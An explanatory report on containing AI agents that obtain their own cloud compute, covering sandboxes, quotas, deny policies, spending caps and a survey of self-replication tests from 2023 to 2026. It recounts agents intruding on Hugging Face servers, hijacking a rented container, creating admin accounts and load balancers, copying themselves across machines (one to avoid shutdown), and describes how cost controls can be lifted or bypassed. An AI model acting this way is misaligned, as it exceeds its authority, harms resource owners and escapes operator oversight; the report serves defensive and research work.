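# Containing AI agents that provision their own compute and spawn sub-agents

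## What it means for an agent to obtain its own compute

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It receives a task, issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next command. These commands run on a machine that a person has usually set up beforehand, but agents can now also obtain machines themselves by requesting a server from a cloud provider, opening an account with a hosting company, or starting another agent that comes with its own environment. Self-provisioned compute means computing resources that an agent, rather than a person, has created or made usable.

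Much of this is routine, and companies sell products for it. The narrower safety concern is that an operator's limits and records are mostly tied to the environment the operator prepared, so a machine the agent obtains later may have neither.

### The parts of the system

The harness is the software around the model that passes its requests to tools, returns the results and applies permissions. The agent's commands normally run in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what its code can reach. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models in sandboxes, and UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts the limits by what they restrict: the tools a model may use, its ability to break out into the host machine, and its contact with other systems over the network.

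Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system, using part of a physical computer's resources. In a container, which is lighter, programs share the core of the host's operating system, called the kernel, but see only part of the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) names the Linux features that containers rely on: namespaces, which give a group of programs its own view of files, users and network, and control groups, which limit its processor time and memory. A flaw in the shared kernel can let code escape a container, and UK AISI supplies virtual machines for its riskier tests. Large operators run thousands of containers with Kubernetes, software that starts and stops them across a cluster of machines in small units called pods. With a cloud function, the customer supplies only a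 piece of code, and the provider finds a machine to run it whenever something calls it.

Customers create all of these through the provider's control plane, the interface for creating, changing and deleting resources. Amazon Web Services' *Control planes and data planes* lists what happens when a customer launches one server. The control plane finds a physical host with room, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. A request for a machine is therefore also a request for a place on the network and a service identity, the account and permissions under which the machine acts in the cloud. Any program on the machine can use those permissions, including whatever an agent runs there.

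Software that creates machines automatically is older than language models. Kubernetes controllers, for instance, compare the state of a cluster with the state its owner wants and correct the difference. A developer writes a controller's rules and can inspect them before they run. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An agent decides what to do while it is running, so nobody can inspect its provisioning behaviour in advance.

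### Granted, delegated, bought and taken

The simplest case is compute that the operator grants for the task. OpenAI described such an arrangement in its August 2026 report on a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Each training or evaluation run received its own isolated container, with tools such as a command line, Python and a browser, and OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that starts a container only when the model first makes a tool call that needs one. The service uses a standard recipe for the container, so the model determines when it starts but not what kind of machine it is.

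An agent with delegated permission chooses both. SkyPilot, an open-source tool that launches computing jobs across different clouds, includes written instructions for coding agents. In SkyPilot's example, the agent runs on the user's computer and launches clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) in the user's existing cloud accounts. It submits experiments to the clusters, logs in to inspect the results and tears down idle clusters.

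An agent that buys compute may start without an account. On 30 April 2026 the hosting company Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open an account on a user's behalf, start a paid subscription and deploy software. Cloudflare built the protocol with the payments company Stripe, and according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026), no person has to visit a dashboard, copy an access token or type in card details. The user has still approved the arrangement, but the new account has its own settings and logs, which the operator's existing monitoring may not cover.

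An agent can obtain compute by taking over machines whose owners or renters never agreed to it. During the July 2026 incident, an OpenAI agent gained full control of a container that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to relay outbound traffic. The security failure was in the customer's application, which accepted requests without authentication. Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation had not been breached. Agents in the same incident also ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines.

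An agent can take compute that was never delegated to it while using valid credentials. Foster separates capability from authority, so being able to spend money or delete a database does not give an agent permission to do so for every goal. If an operator gives an agent cloud credentials to repair a website and the agent launches a GPU server for something else, it has taken that server even though every login was valid. An access log alone would not reveal this, because it depends on what the operator asked for.

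### Why operators allow it

One reason to start containers on demand is to reduce waiting. Anthropic at first started a container for every session, including sessions that never used one. After it switched to on-demand containers, the median wait for a model's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

Cost is another reason to let agents obtain their own compute for research, where the need for machines rises and falls unpredictably. Both Modal and SkyPilot demonstrated this with autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which a coding agent runs machine-learning experiments on its own. Modal left an agent working on an OpenAI challenge for 15 hours, during which it ran 113 experiments over 238 GPU-hours, an average of about 16 GPUs at a time. Modal reports that the core training runs finished five times faster than on a single workstation and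 used a fraction of the resources of a dedicated cluster. SkyPilot gave its agent 16 GPUs, so it could try a dozen or more combinations at once instead of one idea every five minutes. Both companies have an interest in the result, but it is hard to dispute that running experiments in parallel saves time.

Tedium is another reason to let an agent provision compute. A person who starts a cluster by hand has to know the right settings, find the cheapest cloud, handle credentials safely and, as SkyPilot notes, remember to set the machine to stop automatically. An agent that takes over the task also takes over these precautions. Foster sketches a failure in which an agent monitoring a cloud deployment notices an anomaly and provisions resources in response, and the cost becomes visible only after the agent has overrun its budget.

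### Where the commands run and where the model runs

An agent depends on tool compute, the machines where its commands and programs run, and inference compute, the machines where the model itself runs, normally in a data centre that the developer owns or rents. Careful operators keep the two apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a trusted program outside the sandbox makes every call to the model, and that the sandbox has neither a key to the model nor an address for it.

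If an agent gains control of a stranger's server, the server carries out the agent's commands, but each new command still comes from the model running on the developer's hardware. The commands stop when the developer stops the model. OpenAI did this on 25 July 2026, when it ended all training and inference for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion and for models derived from it. OpenAI didn't have to find every outside machine first, but it did have to find every running version of the model in its own systems, which took more than one pass. The shutdown of the model family's workloads had looked complete on 23 July, but OpenAI later found one more version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July.

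A copy of the weights running elsewhere would keep running even if the developer switched off every instance of its own. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable hardware can run it. To stop the copy, someone would have to find the machine and persuade or compel its owner to turn it off. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term covers both situations, though their remedies have little in common.

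An agent that obtains an access key to its own model can start more instances of itself from any server. Anthropic's earlier design kept credentials in the same container as the code that the model wrote, and Anthropic warned that an attacker who obtained them could "spawn fresh, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them." Those sessions still run on the developer's machines, and the developer can cancel the key. But on rented GPUs, an agent could run an openly published model as a second agent without stealing any weights, and the first model's developer could not switch that second agent off.

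Stopping inference also does not stop ordinary programs. A script already running on a foreign server, or a rented machine that bills by the hour, can keep running without a model.

### How operators lose sight of a new machine

Logging is often the first safeguard lost when an agent obtains its own compute. In Anthropic's service, the harness calls each tool with a name and an input and gets back a string of text, and a session log outside the sandbox keeps the events. If a tool call creates a server, the log contains the request and the reply. It shows what programs then do on that server only if the agent queries the server and gets a response. The cloud provider may keep its own record, but probably no one is collecting it if the agent opened the account an hour ago.

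The new machine may also have wider permissions than the agent's sandbox did. METR guards against a similar risk by blocking its sandboxes from the internal address where Amazon's servers get their credentials. Otherwise, code in a sandbox might use the credentials of the machine it runs on.

Network rules are also local. By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other containers in the same test, because METR's rules apply to pods in areas of the cluster labelled as sandboxes. A server that an agent started in another cloud would not have that label. METR cautions in its documentation that the guarantees do not carry over automatically even to sandboxes that its own staff place with Modal or on Amazon's servers. New resources can also open a route into internal systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used cloud credentials they had obtained to create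 public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to the machines behind them. This potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure.

Finally, a resource can be orphaned, meaning that a machine, account or sub-agent (an agent that another agent started) keeps running after the task or parent behind it has ended. Foster notes that a child agent may outlive its parent and pursue its own goal with its own accumulated context, which makes it harder to judge than a leftover program. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which its models had created. Accounts deserve particular attention in such a clean-up because they still grant access but use too few resources to be noticed on a bill. A refund does not necessarily end access either. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and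 Wang, 2026) describes a purchase whose refund returns the money but leaves the credential that came with it working.

### A permitted request that returns too much

An agent can gain wider permissions without an attack or ill intent. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise the files in one storage folder, and the job is too large for the agent's container. The operator allows the agent to create virtual machines in the company's Google Cloud project. The task requires only one machine that can read that folder.

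The agent sends the create command with a size and a location but no service account, Google's term for a service identity. Google Cloud then attaches the project's default service account, as it does for every virtual machine that customers create from the command line or web console unless they specify otherwise. In an older organisation, that account may hold the Editor role, which Google can grant automatically. For organisations created after 3 May 2024, the automatic grant is off unless the customer turns it on. Tenable's security checklist item *Ensure That Instances Are Not Configured To Use the Default Service Account* warns that Editor allows reading and writing across most Google Cloud services.

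Access scopes, an older kind of limit set on each machine, might still protect the operator, because a request normally has to satisfy both the scopes and the role. The default scopes would restrict this machine to reading storage, writing logs and a few similar functions, which is more than one folder but not disastrous. But Google recommends setting the scope to its widest value and limiting access through a narrow role instead. An agent that widens the scope as recommended but leaves the account at its default has removed one limit without adding the other. Scopes also have no effect on calls made through gRPC, one of the protocols for reaching Google's services.

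The agent now has a machine that can alter other teams' data and create more machines. Its request was within its permissions, and the server costs the same as a properly restricted one would. Zhu and Wang make the general point that "the transaction record can be identical while the resulting action surface differs." In their example, a task is allowed to spend twenty dollars on a single isolated, read-only server. The server arrives with an administrator's credential and a route to outside networks, even though every check on payment and delivery passes.

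Cloud providers check whether whoever creates a machine may give it a particular identity. Amazon separates the permission to launch a server from the permission to assign it a particular role, and Google requires whoever attaches a service account to have permission to act as that account. In the analyst's case, the check passes if the operator has given the agent that permission for every account in the project, perhaps to stop create commands from failing. It is safer to create a new service account that can read only the one folder and to give the agent permission to use only that account. The agent's careless command then returns an error, and the agent has to name the narrow account to get a machine that can read the folder. The agent could also request a machine with no service account, but that machine couldn't open the files because it would have no identity.

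## Quotas, permissions and budgets built for human cloud customers

Cloud providers limited what customers could create long before customers used agents. The limits suit a person who starts a few servers by hand, makes an occasional mistake and reads email alerts the next morning. An agent can use up the same allowances in minutes through the same control plane, so a limit that blocks requests gives much more protection than one that only sends an alert hours later.

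### Quotas

A quota limits how much of a resource may exist or be in use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets default quotas for every account, and most apply to a single region, a geographic area with its own data centres. If a new server would take the account over its quota for that region, AWS rejects the request immediately.

Quotas for GPU servers limit the number of virtual processors (vCPUs), not the number of machines or the dollars spent. In an example from AWS, a customer whose quota allows two servers of one GPU type, with 96 vCPUs each, can instead run one server of a newer type with 192 vCPUs. The same quota therefore covers hardware of very different price and power.

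Customers request a higher quota through a web console or the command line, separately for each region, and AWS reviews every request. An increase usually takes less than one working day, by the estimate in a TU Delft ICT Innovation guide, whose example account starts with a quota of zero for one group of GPU servers. An agent with command-line credentials could submit the request itself unless the operator has withheld that permission.

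Microsoft's Azure also counts vCPUs by region, within each subscription (its unit of billing and access). Google Cloud sets quotas by project and often by region, but it also limits the total GPUs a project may use across all regions, so a project can't exceed that total by spreading GPUs across regions. With all of these providers, though, a second account, subscription or project normally has its own quotas, and an operator's quotas don't apply to machines that an agent obtains in someone else's account.

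Kubernetes administrators can set similar limits within a single cluster by dividing it into namespaces (unrelated to Linux namespaces) and giving each one a quota. The cluster then rejects any new pod that would take its namespace over the quota for processors, memory, GPUs or number of pods. Resource use is counted by what pods request, which may differ from what they actually use, and lowering a quota doesn't remove pods that are already running. An agent with permission to create namespaces could also start work in a new one that has no quota.

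### Permissions and deny policies

A quota limits how many machines an account can hold, while a permission determines whether a given user can create them. Large customers usually group their AWS accounts into an organisation, and its administrators can attach a service control policy to some or all of them. Such a policy could stop anyone from launching GPU servers, or from launching anything outside one region. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the policy grants no permissions. Users can do only what the policy and their own permissions both allow.

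AWS checks the policy at each request, so there is no delay, and an administrator of a single member account can't lift it. But the policy doesn't restrict users in the management account, from which the company governs the organisation, so an agent with credentials there could ignore it. It also doesn't stop a server that is already running, because the server needs no further permission to continue.

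Google Cloud and Azure have close equivalents. Google's deny policies override any permission a user holds elsewhere, and an administrator can attach them to a whole organisation or to one project. Azure Policy can reject requests to create a forbidden type of resource or to use a forbidden region.

AWS's permissions boundary is narrower and sets the most that one user or role can do. (A role is a set of permissions that a person or machine can take on.) Without further limits, an agent allowed to create roles for its servers could create one more powerful than its own, attach it to a new server and work from there. An administrator can prevent this by allowing the agent to create only roles with the same boundary as its own. This fails if the agent can also edit or remove the boundary, so the agent must not have that permission.

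The analyst's agent in the earlier example got too much access through the identity attached to its new machine. AWS and Google require a separate permission to attach an identity to a machine, beyond the one to launch it, and Azure requires a similar permission to assign an existing managed identity. Kubernetes has no separate permission for this, so anyone who can create pods in a namespace can normally run them under any service account in that namespace. An operator therefore has to keep powerful service accounts in a namespace where the agent can't create pods.

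AWS advises customers to use quotas and access policies together to control usage. Both can block a request before it creates a machine, but a request made with stolen credentials succeeds whenever the same request from the owner would.

### Budget alerts and automatic actions

A budget alert tells the customer that spending has passed a threshold, but doesn't by itself stop the spending. Anyone with permission to edit the budget can raise the threshold. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and warns customers of a further delay between using a resource and being billed for it. Costs can therefore run well past the threshold before AWS sends an alert. Azure evaluates its budgets about once a day and leaves resources running even if spending has passed the threshold.

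The Chinese provider Huawei Cloud updates budgets and alerts every hour, according to its *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024), so long delays are not inherent in cloud billing.

Customers can also attach an action to a budget, to run either automatically or after a person approves it. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes two kinds. One applies a deny policy, and the other targets particular servers or databases in the account. Both depend on the same delayed data as the alert. A deny policy applied at that point prevents further launches but leaves existing servers running. To target servers, the customer has to choose them in advance, so the action misses any that an agent creates later. A company's management account can apply a deny policy to another account but can't target servers there.

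AWS has published an open-source add-on, Budget Controls for AWS, that tags supported resources automatically, so customers don't have to choose servers in advance. It can stop or delete those resources when the budget runs out. According to AWS, though, the default is only to remind the account owner that a resource is in use, unless the customer changes its tag.

### Spending caps

A spending cap blocks or shuts down use when spending reaches a set limit. The software developer Willison (2026) describes the cap he wants in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*: "after $X/month, cut this thing off and return errors." Google Cloud launched spending caps in July 2026, and AWS did so on 16 September. Azure has long had a spending limit on subscriptions that come with free credit, but ordinary pay-as-you-go customers can't use it.

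Google's spend caps act quickly but cover few services. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap applies to one service in one project, and only four services qualify: two for using AI models and two for running customers' code on demand. Ordinary virtual machines do not qualify. Google enforces caps using quick estimates, because full cost details can take more than 24 hours to appear. Once estimated spending passes the cap, Google blocks new requests to the service but completes those already under way. Persistent resources, such as storage and permanently running machines, stay active and keep generating charges. The customer also pays for any overrun caused by late reporting, and Google suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

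The AWS version is broader. A spend limit covers a whole project, and when the project reaches it, AWS stops all the project's resources. So far AWS has released it to only a limited number of customers, who can apply it to at most ten projects. The customer can also switch on gentler controls that act earlier, based on when AWS expects the project to reach its limit:

- About seven days before, AWS blocks the launch of new resources.
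- About five days before, it pauses idle ones.
- About four days before, it pauses the most expensive active ones.

These controls work for spending that climbs steadily, and they could catch some orphaned machines. An ordinary server counts as idle if, over 14 days, its processor use never reached 5% of capacity and its network traffic stayed below 5 megabytes a day. But an orphaned server that contacts another machine throughout the day could exceed that traffic limit indefinitely and never count as idle.

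Anyone with the right role can easily lift either cap. An AWS project owner can raise or remove the limit at any time. On Google, lifting a cap requires a specific permission, which a customer can grant for the whole billing account or for one project. After someone lifts a Google cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps. Even if nobody does anything, Google lifts the cap on the first day of the next month and the paused services resume, so an agent's faulty program blocked on the 20th could start spending again on the 1st.

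### Eighty machines for twelve hours

An example shows how much the choice of control matters. Suppose a company's AWS account can start eight GPU servers in each of ten regions, and each server costs an illustrative $30 an hour. An agent with the company's credentials starts all of them. The company has set a budget alert at $1,000, but the billing data arrives 12 hours late.

10 regions × 8 servers × $30 × 12 hours = $28,800

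The servers cost $2,400 an hour together, so spending passes the $1,000 threshold after 25 minutes. The alert arrives 11 hours and 35 minutes later. If it arrives at midnight and nobody reads it until eight in the morning, the bill grows by another $19,200.

A 12-hour delay is realistic but not the worst case. AWS typically updates billing data every 8 to 12 hours, so a burst that begins just after an update would cost between $19,200 and $28,800 before the next one. A burst that begins late in the interval might cost much less. But AWS commits only to updating the data at least once a day, and a 24-hour delay would raise the cost to $57,600. Hourly updates like Huawei's would reduce it to about $2,400.

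| Control in place | GPU servers the agent can run | Bill after 12 hours | Bill after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget alert only | 80 | $28,800 | $57,600 |
| Quota of zero in nine of the ten regions | 8 | $2,880 | $5,760 |
| Deny policy for all regions but one | 8 | $2,880 | $5,760 |
| Deny policy for GPU servers | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| AWS spend limit of $1,000 | 80, until AWS pauses the project | at most $1,000 | at most $1,000 |

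The quota and the regional deny policy give the same figure, but the quota is easier for an agent to change. An agent could request a higher quota in the other nine regions and might have it the next day, while changing the deny policy would require administrative rights over the organisation. The policy also holds in every account to which the company applies it, whereas ten accounts with the same quotas could hold 800 servers.

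An automatic budget action wouldn't change the first row, because it runs on the same data as the alert. It would save the $19,200 that accrues overnight only if it stopped all eighty servers. A deny policy applied at that moment wouldn't stop any of them. Google's spend caps wouldn't help in a comparable Google Cloud project either, because they don't cover virtual machines.

The spend-limit row needs a qualification, because AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay in a month but doesn't promise to stop the machines as soon as spending reaches it. The early controls couldn't help with a burst like this, which goes from nothing to $1,000 in 25 minutes. For customers reactivating a paused project, AWS calculates the lowest new limit from the month's spending so far "plus any usage that was not charged," so machines can apparently keep running past the limit at AWS's expense.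 If they ran for 12 hours at that rate, the customer would owe $1,000 and the agent would have used $28,800 worth of computing.

### Bills from agents and leaked keys

The most publicized bills of 2025 and 2026 came mainly from stolen keys, but agents have also run up large bills without any attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a financial company that used an agent to reconcile ledger entries. The agent came across a corrupted record, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. Churchill's company sells AI services, but he takes the case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant.

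Any alert based on daily billing data would have come too late, but a quota of ten calls a minute would have held the hour's bill to roughly $2,000. The calls cost about $3.30 each on average.

A smaller case from May 2026 involved cloud servers. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network, to scan it. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received an AWS bill of $6,531.30. Most of the account comes from a member of the network who talked with the agent, not from the operator, so it is better evidence for the size of the bill than for what the operator had told the agent to do.

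A small customer's low usual spending offers little protection when its keys leak. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports on a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers obtained its access keys from a server and spent $14,000 in one day on Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. If they spent it evenly, they would have spent between $4,700 and $7,000 in the 8 to 12 hours between budget updates. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a larger loss by a team of three developers in Mexico. Somebody used the team's Google key for two days in February 2026, mostly on Gemini text and image models. In both cases the thieves obtained inference compute without needing to run servers in the victim's account.

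The best-documented theft was from METR. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw had silently disabled the server's login page. An attacker took a key for publicly available models from the server and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) values the usage at about $600,000, although the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and to spurious error messages about rate limits, and the internal dashboard didn't show everyone which requests had hit those limits. Since METR wasn't paying, spending had no natural ceiling, and METR had no way at the time to set a limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts to its keys "where possible" and now monitors for unusual use. The alerts would presumably have shortened the three weeks,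 but they still rely on someone to respond.

A spending cap could have counted the usage covered by those free credits. For services whose costs it can estimate quickly, Google calculates spending at list price and ignores credits and discounts, so grant-funded usage still counts towards the cap. A cap based on the invoice would have recorded no spending throughout the METR theft.

Providers have responded mostly by improving spending controls. Besides spend caps, Google added a feature that looks for abnormal daily costs and identifies the three billing items most responsible for the increase. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced dollar limits for individual users and groups in Bedrock. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reports that administrators can give researchers a higher limit than accountants, for example, and block further spending when someone reaches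 their limit. These limits cover model use, including the tokens that sub-agents consume, but not servers that an agent starts elsewhere in AWS.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports a November 2026 warning from Google that criminals are still stealing keys to run AI workloads or resell access, with bills that can reach $100,000 in minutes. At that speed, even a spending cap based on quick estimates might act too late to prevent a large loss.

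### Whether a spending limit is a safety limit

A spending limit arguably protects against more than a large bill. Quotas and deny policies require the operator to foresee which services an agent might use, whereas a limit on a whole AWS project takes effect whatever the agent spent the money on. It also stops the project's resources, including any the operator has forgotten. A low limit also restricts how much computing an agent can buy. At $30 an hour, $20 buys 40 minutes on a single GPU server, which is far too little to train a large model or keep a copy of one running for long.

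Willison argues that hard caps should apply unless customers explicitly opt out. He acknowledges that businesses don't want a budget to make their applications fail, but expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. His argument is convincing for spending, since the people in the cases above either had no cap or learned about the problem too late.

As a safety limit, though, a spending cap has a basic weakness, because a resource's price is a poor guide to what an agent can do with it. At an illustrative one cent an hour, a small server costs about $7 a month, so an agent could run two all month under a $20 limit, the lowest that AWS accepts, and use them to store data or relay traffic beyond the operator's monitoring. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which the resources are free: an agent uses four aliases to enrol four workers, although its operator allows only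 one. All four pass a budget check, so Zhu and Wang want a separate authorisation step after each acquisition.

A cap also protects only whoever set it. When an agent uses a stolen key or another company's server, the owner of that key or server pays, and the agent's operator sees no change in its spending. Better controls on the operator's account could make outside resources more useful to an agent that keeps trying to finish its task, though none of these cases shows an agent responding that way.

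Shutting down resources can itself cause damage. If a customer has let AWS pause the most expensive resources, AWS copies the disks of any servers among them and then terminates the servers. It also deletes the weights of certain custom models in Bedrock, which the customer then has to retrain. If the customer takes no action for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the paused project's data. So an agent that overspends by mistake could take a company's working application offline. After a break-in, investigators would still have the disk copies, but they would lose anything held only in a terminated server's memory.

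A cap only restrains an agent that can't change it. Developers often give a coding agent their own credentials, and if the developer owns the project, the agent may be able to raise or remove the limit. Under AWS's new system, every project has a deny policy that none of its users can change. The policy's first rule, "BlockOrgEscape", prevents them from closing the account or accepting an invitation to another organisation. In December 2026, AWS also previewed Greenlight, a service that enforces rules a company has written for its agents and that the agents can't alter, according to Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*.

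An operator can get much of the same effect with older tools by keeping the right to change budgets, quotas and policies in an account the agent has no credentials for. A deny policy can then rule out the machines and regions the task doesn't need, and a low quota can limit use of the rest. The spending cap would guard against mistakes the operator hadn't foreseen.

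## Tests of resource acquisition and self-copying, 2023 to 2026

Operators who rely on quotas and deny policies assume that an agent cannot get the withheld resources another way. Theorists doubted this well before language models could use tools. Armstrong and colleagues (2012) and Babcock and colleagues (2017) wrote about confining a highly capable AI. According to *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026), the working conclusion of that literature is that a capable AI in a box will find its way out.

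The reasoning builds on an older problem in computer security, described by Butler Lampson in 1973, that a confined program can leak information through channels nobody thought to list. The program needs only one open route, so whoever confines it has to close them all, and a more capable program should find more of the routes they missed. Takashita gives a small modern example with a coding agent. Removing every tool named for a particular effect still left the agent able to produce five of ten effects, because it also had a command line.

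This is a good reason to expect gaps in any containment system, but it doesn't show how capable an AI must be to exploit one, or how long it would keep running after it escaped. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out by testing agents on some of the tasks that escaping and staying running would require.

### Twelve tasks in 2023

The group that became METR ran an early test for an ability it called "autonomous replication and adaptation" (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). An AI system with this ability can make money, use the money to get more computing power, install its own weights and harness on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition leaves out stealing the weights because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else leaked or stole them.

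"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" (2023) describes four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The researchers tested each agent on the same 12 tasks, for 48 runs in total. They checked actions that could affect the outside world and simulated some of the results. They overrode refusals because they were testing what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do. The prompt for the simplest agent gave it the ultimate goal "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible."

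The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed 3 more. All nine successes came from four easy tasks: finding a password on a computer, making a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a figure on Wikipedia.

Two of the harder tasks required cloud servers, and the researchers supplied an Amazon account for them. In one, the agent had to set up GPT-J, an openly published language model. One agent launched a large server and downloaded some relevant code but got no further, and another failed to save the key it needed to log in. No agent made real progress on the other task, which was to download a model and train it to handle longer texts. Agents also had trouble opening accounts. One that needed web hosting gave up on the first provider at a security check, then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a second provider's website.

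Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but warned that the results offered little assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also tested those models during training.

### Copying onto a machine already at hand

A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported much higher success rates on a narrower task. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), they tested agents built on two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and left it to work alone. In ten trials each, the Llama agent produced a separate working copy five times and the Qwen agent nine times, and neither ever refused. The researchers chose open models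 so that the copies could run their own inference and keep running after the original stopped.

The title claims more than the experiment supports. The machine had eight GPUs, enough to run two agents at once, and the agent started in the folder that held its own files. It had to work out which programs it consisted of and start a second set, but it didn't have to buy anything or hide from anyone. In three trials the Llama agent did not know how to copy itself, and in one failed trial an agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault. In a separate demonstration, an agent copied itself to avoid being shut down, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to do so when a shutdown signal arrived.

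The same group then tested 32 models, again with ten trials each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 32 copied themselves onto a target that the agent could already access. The smallest of the 11 had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10% of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. By early 2025, models that a hobbyist could run could sometimes copy their own files and start the copies, provided someone else supplied the hardware.

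### RepliBench

UK AISI tested the other parts of the process. Its benchmark, RepliBench (Black et al., 2025), has 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining money and compute, obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. Some of the tasks resemble what a cloud provider would see, such as buying compute from a provider or passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services use to verify identity.

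The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks scores on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining compute and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping their access to it.

RepliBench scores each task separately, which makes the overall danger hard to judge. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The way a benchmark counts repeated attempts also matters. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but the score counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds.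 A model that succeeds only 7% of the time on each attempt would reach 50% on that measure. That success rate is enough for an agent that can retry safely, but not for one that loses its account after the first suspicious attempt.

### The whole chain in 2026

The earlier results are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test that combined several of the steps. The agent had to take control of a vulnerable server, copy a model and harness onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. Claude and GPT models installed an open Qwen model because they can't copy their own weights, which stay with their developers.

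| Model | Released | Runs refused | Working copies in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

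Almost all of Claude's improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6 gained full control in 35 of 36 and got a copy working in 29. Within nine months, Anthropic's models had largely overcome the difficulty with copying that UK AISI observed in 2025, at least in this simple setting.

The percentages leave out refusals, which make a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs because it refused more than half of them. Refusals provide some protection but are not dependable. The open Qwen models also refused often, but whether they did depended on how the researchers described the task.

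Some of the open models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6 27B, which runs on a single data-centre GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs it did not refuse. In another experiment, the researchers started it once on a machine in Canada and gave it no more help. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. All four machines belonged to the experiment, which the researchers then ended.

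The newest model they tested dates from March 2026, so current models would probably do better on the same servers.

### The rogue replication threat model

In 2024, METR described how such abilities could combine into what it called rogue replication. Agents would earn money, honestly or through crime, and spend it on compute to run more copies of themselves. They would also have to survive attempts by companies and governments to stop them. Air and colleagues describe this as a distinct class of threat. The "rogue deployments" in METR's 2026 assessment of AI companies are a broader category, because they include agents that never leave their developer's data centre.

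Whether such a population grows depends on what each copy earns and what it costs to run. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the GPU Qwen3.6 27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. A copy that earns less can't pay its rent. If each copy earns twice its rent, it can pay for a second copy, and the population could double every month for as long as paying work and GPUs were available.

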